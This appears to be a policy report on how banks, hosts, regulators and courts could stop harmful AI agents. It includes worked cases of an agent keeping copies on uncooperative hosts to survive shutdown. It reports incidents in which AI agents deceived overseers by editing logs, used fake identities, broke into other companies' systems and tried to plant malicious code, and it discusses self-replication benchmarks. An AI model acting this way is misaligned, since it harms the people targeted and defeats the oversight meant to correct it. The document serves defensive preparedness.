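A court order is much less likely to stop an agent that has copies running on several hosts. If three hosting companies each run one copy, and each has an independent 90% chance of shutting it down, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. If one company is in a country where hosts ignore such orders, its copy keeps running.

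## Who may order a freeze, and what happens when it is wrong

A hosting company rarely needs a court order to switch off a customer's server, because its terms of service usually allow it. Most of the fast stops in earlier cases relied on this kind of authority. Tether and Circle chose to freeze the Binance thieves' coins, and Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. These companies could act quickly because they didn't need outside approval, but this also meant that nobody else checked their decisions.

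### Five kinds of authority

| Who orders the stop | Evidence needed | Notice | Review | Route to reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | None, for its own agent | None | None | Issue new credentials |
| A service, under its own terms | Whatever the contract requires, often only suspicion | Often none until access stops | The firm's complaints process, then a lawsuit | The firm reopens the account, or a court makes it do so |
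| A regulator | The test in its statute, such as imminent danger | Often none in an emergency | A court, afterwards | The regulator accepts that the operator has fixed the fault |
| A court | Enough to persuade a judge | Sometimes only after the order takes effect | A later hearing or an appeal | The judge lifts or narrows the order |
| A government using emergency powers | Varies, and officials may keep it secret | Sometimes none | A court, afterwards | The government withdraws the order, sometimes in stages |

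Customers have some protection against a service's decisions, but it is weakest in an emergency. UK rules that took effect in April 2026 require banks to give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing most new customers' accounts, except when they suspect serious crime. A British bank that has reported a payment as suspicious may commit an offence by telling the customer why it is holding the money. The EU's Digital Services Act gives people more protection when an online platform suspends their accounts, entitling them to a statement of reasons and at least six months to complain.

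A service that can block a program may not have a clear legal right to do so. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company whose software collected public profiles, and a US court ordered LinkedIn to lift the block while the case continued. According to Perez, LinkedIn won only in late 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, based on its user agreement. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one.

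Aviation regulators have a much clearer procedure for ending a stop. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020 and required specific repairs before each aircraft flew again. AI law has no equivalent procedure, so when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, no statute set the conditions for restoring them.

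### What stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's *The Law of Stop* treats stopping a machine as a legal practice as well as a technical one, and asks four questions about it:

- What can people stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and who may object?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts?

Deciding who may stop an AI agent is harder than deciding who may stop an escalator, where anyone who sees a trapped rider may press the button. The victim may notice the agent's theft, but only the bank can block the payments and only the model provider can read the agent's instructions.

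Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under fixed rules, and Perez resolved their disagreements with a set procedure. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
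|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80% |
| A private organisation withdrew it | 76 | 6% |
| A regulator or government | 58 | 5% |
| A court | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 3% |
| An automatic cutoff in the system | 32 | 3% |

The 80% includes harms that were over before anyone could react. If a car crashed and its maker withdrew the software afterwards, Perez did not count the withdrawal as a stop. The database also leaves out harms that nobody reported, and successful stops that drew little attention are probably less likely to appear in it.

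In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez sorted these by whether the gap was legal authority or technical means:

| Group | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 (92%) | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 (90%) | 14 |
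| Harm from false or damaging information | 236 (83%) | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 (20%) | 51 |
| Agentic systems, any kind of harm | 5 (14%) | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the others. Of the 30 technical gaps, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Six cases tell us little about an agent that works through bank accounts and API keys, so the row is weak evidence that such agents mainly need better off-switches.

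The economic figure is shaky too. Perez's rules classed deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, although reliably screening such content in advance is also technically infeasible. The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding that nothing stopped most of the reported harms is much more reliable than the split between legal and technical gaps.

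### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. They come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Just three apply to an AI system while it is running:

- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. A business that uses such a system must suspend it when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but no public authority can press the button.
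- South Korea lets the head of any central government agency ask for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. An agent that only stole money would not meet this test.
- Vietnam requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can order a suspension themselves.

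Perez counted only rules written for AI, leaving out laws on older activities that now involve AI. The powers to freeze bank accounts and seize servers are much older than AI agents, so a British magistrate can freeze an agent's bank account today without any AI law. The gap is widest where no older power fits, for instance if officials need a cloud company to stop one agent within minutes.

Perez proposes an emergency power for the agency that oversees a system. The agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and those running the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a particular agent's activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. It would have to give reasons and limit disruption to other users. Each order would specify the conditions for resuming and who could certify that the operator had met them, and would expire after a short period unless the agency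 showed again that it was necessary.

Companies would have to maintain the means to carry out a stop order and agree on a plan before deployment, because a host can't invent a way to isolate one agent during an emergency. They would also have to check that the order was genuine. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

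### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US Secretary of Homeland Security a narrower emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917, and it went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It had not become law by early October, and it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

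The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or doing something unintended that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage.
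2. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, which can range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.
3. The company preserves the model and its records, warns users where practicable and confirms that it has obeyed.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile.
5. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
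6. The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Disobeying could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that used the full 48 hours might wait a week for its first answer. The bill gives the company's customers no right to petition, so a hospital that relied on the model would depend on the company to appeal.

The sponsors say the bill addresses the break-in at Hugging Face (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in, so OpenAI could argue that the Secretary had no power to act.

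The bill would also do little about ordinary crime. The agent in Case B, stealing $2,000 an hour, would need almost six years to cause $100 million in damage. The Secretary could not use this power to make a bank freeze an account either.

### Ending an agent's legal authority along with its access

An operator may still be responsible for what its agent does after a credential is revoked. Suppose the importer in Case A revokes its agent's mailbox token at noon, and five minutes later the agent places an order from another account. A supplier that reasonably believed the agent still acted for the importer might insist on payment.

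In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose withdrawing an agent's legal authority and technical access together. An independent registry would link each agent to a responsible person or company. Contracts that software can check would state what the agent may do, and a program would compare each action with them before it went ahead. An instruction to terminate the agent would take effect in the contract and the software at the same time. Sub-agents would hold credentials derived from their parent's, so revoking the parent's credentials would also revoke all of theirs.

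The supplier would run its own check and refuse the 12:05 order, so nobody would have to argue later about what the supplier had believed. Banks and other firms would also turn away unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues recognise that restricting an agent by mistake can put its operator in breach of contract, so their contracts would limit in advance how far an automated safeguard could restrict the agent.

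The proposal depends on wide adoption, and its benefits are still theoretical. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a basis in legislation among their open questions. They also accept that it can't stop someone from copying a downloadable model onto a machine outside the system. The copy could still do business with anyone who didn't check the registry.

### $42.4 million frozen before the warrant

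Two Thai businessmen are suing Tether in New York over $42.4 million in USDT. Tether blocked their ten addresses within two and a half minutes on 30 October 2025, according to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*. The seizure warrant cited in the complaint is dated 19 February 2026, 112 days later. PYMNTS's *Tether Accused in Lawsuit of Improperly Freezing 42.4 Million Stablecoins* reports that the men sued on 31 August.

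The dispute doesn't establish that Tether froze the wrong coins. A judge eventually issued a warrant, and waiting for it would have given the owners almost four months to move the money. But if the men are innocent, the 112-day delay cost them about $520,000 in interest, assuming a 4% annual rate on $42.4 million.

Yellow, a crypto news site, describes a similar lawsuit by Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas firm, over $44.7 million in eight wallets. Appeals to Tether itself rarely seem to succeed. The law firm EMM Legal reports in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in a recent 12-month period and has removed only 3.6% of all the addresses it has ever blacklisted. The low figure could mean that most freezes were correct or that innocent owners couldn't prove their case, so it isn't an error rate. Tether has destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025,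 so an owner who wins might need new coins rather than an unblocked address.

### Payment blockades without a court order

Private firms can also cut off a customer under political pressure. In late 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Within weeks, without a court order, Amazon stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America stopped handling its donations. The US Treasury said in January 2011 that it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, but the blockade continued. WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue.

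There was no official order for WikiLeaks to appeal against. One way to restore payments was a contract claim in Iceland against Valitor, a card-payment company that had cut off the firm collecting the donations. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled against Valitor in 2013, more than two years after the blockade began. By then WikiLeaks was also taking bitcoin. The episode supports Denton's view that a few payment firms have great power over an organisation's income, but it is also a warning about letting them decide alone who deserves to be paid.

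Pressure on banks can also affect whole industries. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. A banking regulator, the FDIC, had separately published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included both scams and lawful trades such as firearms sales. Payday lenders and others complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

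Internal reviews did not find that the Justice Department had set out to close lawful businesses. But a bank earns little from a small customer and may face a costly investigation if it keeps the wrong one, so it has good reason to drop anyone in a suspect category. If a regulator labelled payments by AI agents "high-risk", banks might refuse all agents, including the importer's.

### What a wrongly stopped agent costs other people

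A mistaken freeze often harms people who had no part in the decision. Suppose an agent prepares an importer's payroll, and a bank freezes the company's account on Thursday because of an odd payment to a new supplier. The staff don't get paid on Friday, and some may miss their rent. The bank could instead block payments to new recipients and let through transfers to employees the company has paid for months. This would stop most thefts, though not one in which the agent had added a fake employee to the payroll months earlier.

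A mistaken freeze is more dangerous in a hospital. If an agent loses its credentials while moving medication orders between two systems, some orders may end up in neither. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. Staff could go back to paper only where they still had the forms and knew how to use them.

Even a justified stop can leave a system in a dangerous state. Perez gives the example of a crude oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the driver had not set enough handbrakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

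Perez therefore wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a duty to provide a minimum service while AI is unavailable, enough to assess patients or authorise payments. The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker, because it would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules but doesn't repeat this requirement in the section on emergency orders. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity.

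### Freezing first or asking first

The best argument for freezing first is that stolen money is usually harder to recover than frozen money is to release. The Binance thieves could have sold all their stablecoins if the issuers had waited for a court order. If a bank freezes an account by mistake, the customer still owns the money and can ask for compensation.

Supporters of prior approval can reply that later review often comes too late or never. A business whose money is frozen may be unable to pay a lawyer, and it can fail before it wins its case. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because officials had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government then issued a second ban with the same effect. Perez records that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A judge who sees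 the evidence before a freeze can also resist the kind of pressure that WikiLeaks' payment firms faced.

A simple model shows how the choice depends on the speed of review. Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful, h the harm it does per hour, and w the cost per hour of stopping an innocent one. If prior approval takes A hours and correcting a mistaken freeze takes R hours, freezing first costs less on average when:

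p > wR / (wR + hA)

If h is $2,000, w is $400, and approval and correction each take 24 hours, freezing first is better whenever the agent is more than 17% likely to be harmful. If correction takes seven days, as it could under the AI Kill Switch Act, the threshold rises to 58%. For an agent in a hospital, where a mistaken stop might cost $38,000 an hour, the threshold is 95% even if correction takes only 24 hours.

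The formula assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer and that losses grow steadily, but a delay of one hour can make a payroll fail. It still supports letting banks and issuers freeze ordinary payments on reasonable suspicion, as long as someone independent reviews the freeze within a day or so. If a freeze expired unless a judge renewed it, the firm or agency that imposed it would have to act quickly to keep it in place. Under such a rule, Tether would have had to release the $42.4 million or get a judge to renew the freeze within days.

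## Using several chokepoints together: three worked emergencies

Once someone has the authority to stop an agent, the outcome depends on which firms act, in what order and how quickly. The times and sums in these three emergencies are assumptions, except where they come from a real incident. As in the earlier formula, the harm before each stop is the harm rate multiplied by the total time for detection, attribution, decision, execution and propagation.

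### Case A: ten minutes from the first phone call

The importer's agent misreads a supplier's email and starts buying useless stock with the company card at $20 a minute.

| Time | What happens | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts buying | $0 |
| 09:40 | The bookkeeper notices a run of card alerts and calls the owner | $800 |
| 09:45 | The owner matches the orders to the agent's payment token | $900 |
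| 09:47 | The owner decides to stop the agent | $940 |
| 09:50 | The owner pauses the agent's cloud server, and the buying stops | $1,000 |
| 10:00 | The owner has cancelled the payment token, withdrawn the mailbox grant, revoked both API keys and moved the stablecoins to a new address | $1,000 |
| 10:30 | Suppliers have agreed to cancel $700 of the orders | $300 after refunds |

The formula gives $20 × (40 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 0) = $1,000. Propagation takes no time because the agent runs on a single machine.

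The owner pauses the server first because everything the agent does starts there. Cancelling the payment token first would have stopped the card purchases, but the agent could have kept emailing suppliers. Withdrawing the mailbox grant first might have left the agent able to send emails for up to an hour, until the access token expired.

Pausing the server also keeps its records, which deleting it would destroy. The owner reads them and finds a $250 order the agent placed on 30 days' credit. Cancelling the card would not have stopped the delivery, so the owner has to call the supplier.

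The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, was in a similar position in July 2026 because it controlled the machines its agents ran on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safeguards turned off. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Its activity began on 25 July and went undetected for more than two days, until a security alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

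Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had left on other companies' systems. AISI had to work with GitHub to delete it and to notify the people the agents had contacted.

Some banks are preparing for a similar emergency with their own agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that banks are restricting agents' credentials, blocking their access to passwords and records, and limiting how long agents can work. The banks are also planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. A time limit helps even when nobody is watching. If the importer's agent had needed a person's approval to continue after 30 minutes, it would have spent at most $600.

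### Case B: freezing one account or all of them

The criminal in Case B will not pause the agent's servers, so other firms have to act. In this example, the agent steals $2,000 an hour by phishing and divides the money equally among accounts at three banks, where it stays until the next day. The agent also has a spare bank account. It runs on two rented servers and has two stolen keys for hosted models, but needs only one of each to continue.

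A victim notices a missing payment at hour 6 and calls their bank. By hour 9, the victim's bank and the police have traced the payment to an account at Bank A. They can ask Bank A to freeze the account immediately or spend three more hours finding the other accounts, the servers and the keys.

| Hour | If Bank A freezes its account immediately | If everyone acts together at hour 12 |
|---|---|---|
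| 9 | Bank A freezes $6,000; the agent moves $12,000 out of the other two accounts and switches to new servers | Investigators contact the other banks, the hosting companies and the model providers; the thefts continue |
| 10 | The agent starts stealing again through the spare account and forwards each payment as it arrives | The thefts continue |
| 12 | The thefts continue | The banks freeze accounts holding $24,000, and the other firms cut off the servers and keys |
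| 16 | Investigators find the new servers and have them shut down | Nothing changes, unless an earlier cut failed |
| Total stolen | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Total that escapes | $24,000 | $2,400 on average |

The last figure assumes that each freeze has a 90% chance of success. If each attempt to cut off a server or key has the same chance, and the outcomes are independent, the formula for substitute routes gives a 0.9², or 81%, chance of cutting off both servers, and the same chance of cutting off both keys. The agent can continue only if it keeps at least one of each, and the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4%.

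The result would be much worse if only some of the firms took part. If the banks did nothing, the criminal would have $24,000 to spend on new servers. If the hosting companies and model providers did nothing, the agent could send the next victim a different account number.

Even a successful joint action may only interrupt the criminal. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, foreign attackers open cloud accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. They can also buy stolen accounts, often dormant ones, and several layers of resellers may separate them from the cloud company. In early 2024, US regulators proposed stricter checks on foreign cloud customers and invited alternatives, such as a consortium of providers to combat abuse.

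### When to wait and when to act at once

Waiting gives investigators time to find an agent's other accounts, but the agent does more harm in the meantime. Let H be the harm per hour and w the length of the wait. Let B be the money that an alarmed agent would move out of reach, and e the extra hours it would keep stealing after a warning. Ignoring failed freezes, waiting is worthwhile if:

H × w < B + H × e

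In Case B, H is $2,000, B is $12,000 and e is six hours, so waiting is worthwhile for up to 12 hours. If the agent forwarded its takings every half hour, the other two accounts would hold about $700 and the limit would fall to just over six hours.

The AISI incident shows that an agent can react to a warning. When somebody publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Investigators who relied on what was still visible would have been misled. Firms can prepare without alerting an agent. For instance, a hosting company can copy a server's disk before switching it off, and a bank can hold an outgoing transfer for checks without refusing it.

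Waiting is a mistake if the first cut would stop the agent completely, as in Case A, or if the agent's next action could do irreversible harm, such as deleting a hospital's records. During a long investigation, the agent can also do more damage than a surprise shutdown would prevent. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them during its ten-day investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign. The agent in Case B would steal $480,000 if left running that long.

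The firms must also decide how long to keep the agent cut off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system works against its controllers. Automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that pause trading when share prices crash, suit accidents. Each measure against an adversary should stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The paper is about catastrophes, but the distinction also applies to small losses. The importer can restart its agent after fixing the fault, but if a bank unfreezes the criminal's account too early, the criminal gets the money back.

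### What agents can obtain for themselves

Case C depends on whether an agent can get money, accounts and computing power without a person's help. AISI tested this in April 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying itself to new computers and staying there. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) found that the five models tested could rent cloud computers but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on three-quarters of the task groups when given ten attempts at each task.

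Models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests took place in controlled settings, where no bank or cloud company was trying to shut the agent down.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about accounts, because they involved real companies. In AISI's test, an agent created several fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer. It also left behind accounts with instructions, which later agents found and reused. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials to enter other people's accounts. Agents can therefore obtain accounts without help, at least where a service does not check identities.

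Such behaviour was uncommon in the test. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its instructions, but it also broke the rules in runs without that fault. The most serious attempts failed, one because a maintainer refused to approve the code.

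Newer models may be more likely to act this way. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The evidence that agents can earn enough to pay for their own computing power is weaker. The agents in the July incidents didn't have to, because their operators supplied it or they took it from others.

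### Case C: a copy that nobody will switch off

Suppose an agent with its own wallet keys runs one copy of a downloaded model on each of three rented machines. It has saved $20,000 in ether and pays its hosting companies directly in crypto-assets. It starts running fake online shops that take $300 a day in USDC from customers, and its costs are $200 a day. Two of the hosting companies cooperate with investigators, but the third ignores every request and is in a country whose authorities won't act.

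| Day | What happens | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fake shops open | All three copies run |
| 10 | A marketplace notices a pattern of complaints and calls the police | The thefts |
| 17 | Investigators link the shops to one wallet and three machines | The thefts |
| 19 | The police and the firms agree on a joint action | The thefts |
| 20 | Circle blocks $300 in USDC, two hosting companies shut down their machines, and the marketplace and email providers close the agent's accounts | One copy, with $20,000 in ether |

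The victims have lost $300 × 20, or $6,000, by day 20.

The surviving copy costs about $67 a day to run, because the agent no longer pays for the other two machines. Suppose it can still take $40 a day through websites that don't check identity. It then loses about $27 a day, so its savings will last about 750 days. In that time it would take another $30,000, five times as much as before the joint action. If other services refused it so consistently that it earned nothing, it would run out of money after 300 days without doing further harm to customers. If it found a way to earn more than $67 a day, it could continue indefinitely.

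In this case, investigators can achieve more by cutting the agent off from new victims than by trying to exhaust its savings. They can warn other marketplaces and email providers about its methods, and ask exchanges to watch for its ether. They could also ask the third host's internet provider to disconnect the host, but that would cut off the host's other customers too.

The best time to stop such an agent is before it has spare copies. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an AI system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. On day one, a single cooperative company could have stopped an agent with only one machine. Gruetzemacher warns that the system might later hide dormant copies that restart when the emergency seems over.

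Governments have more drastic options, but these are far out of proportion to a few fake shops. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers how the United States might respond if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened people's survival. It examines shutting down the internet, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the system, and damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space. Covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings might still protect the equipment inside. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be a much more sensible next step in Case C.

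### Emergency plans that leave out the banks

Published plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI system contain little about money or credentials. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Leaving out payments and identities may be reasonable for a system powerful enough to take what it needs, but the agents in the three cases have to pay for servers or get services to accept them.

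*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, recommends managing the risk of losing control of an AI system by controlling where people deploy it, what opportunities it has to affect the world, and what permissions it has. Revoking a credential is one way to withdraw a permission.

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed such emergencies with officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players advised the US president during a huge cyberattack. In the second half, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. RAND invited people from several departments, including the Treasury, which runs US sanctions.

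The players thought the right response depended on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help. They also wanted a detailed plan, faster attribution, trusted communications and ways to work with companies on targeted shutdowns. None of the seven capabilities and five plans that the report lists as player requests involves freezing funds or revoking credentials. The report treats finance as critical infrastructure that needs a backup. This points to a weakness in relying on banks, because an attack that disabled their systems could also prevent them from freezing funds.

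*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers agree on escalation procedures and practise them regularly. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

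Governments have published little about how they would coordinate a response. In March 2026, a British minister answered a parliamentary question about preparations across government for losing control of AI. The written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), describes research programmes but no response plan. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for emergency powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on the emergency-management system it has developed since the early 2000s.

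Banks and AI companies are making separate plans. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that large US banks are working out how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a major AI attack. AI companies are rehearsing too, but focusing on the public and political reaction, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Mills found it unclear how far the federal government had planned for a crisis affecting both industries.

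### Contacts and drills that would save time

Different preparations shorten different delays:

| Delay | What would shorten it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring agents while they work; AISI is adding tools that can flag or block an action during a test |
| Attribution | Named contacts at banks, cloud companies and model providers who can compare evidence the same day |
| Decision | Written thresholds for a stop, and someone on call with the authority to order it |
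| Execution | A tested procedure at each firm, and a quick way to confirm that a request is genuine |
| Propagation | Regular tests of whether every service refuses a revoked credential |

Better contacts would most clearly speed up attribution. After Hugging Face shut out its attackers in July 2026, a week passed before it and OpenAI discovered whose agents they were. In Case B, suppose that contacts at the right firms cut the first trace and the search for the other accounts and servers from three hours to one hour each. The joint action could then happen at hour 8. The agent would have stolen $16,000 instead of $24,000, and an average of $1,600 would escape.

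Acting faster matters most when an agent can empty its accounts quickly. Tether made its first freeze 56 minutes after the Binance theft began. That was fast enough to catch a large sum, but it would be too slow for an agent that forwards each payment within seconds. A bank or issuer can save time by deciding in advance what evidence it will accept and whose requests it will trust. The contacts also need a second way to reach each other, since RAND's players worried that a rogue AI system might compromise ordinary communications.

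RAND's exercises are useful for practising decisions. Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios. But each session is a two-hour discussion around a table, so it can't test whether a bank's fraud team would answer the phone or whether a revoked token would stop working.

Firms could test this with a harmless agent that has a small balance and one credential of each kind. The organisers would order a stop without warning the staff on duty, then record when each service first refused the agent. They should run some drills at weekends, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its production systems on a Saturday and stayed until Monday.
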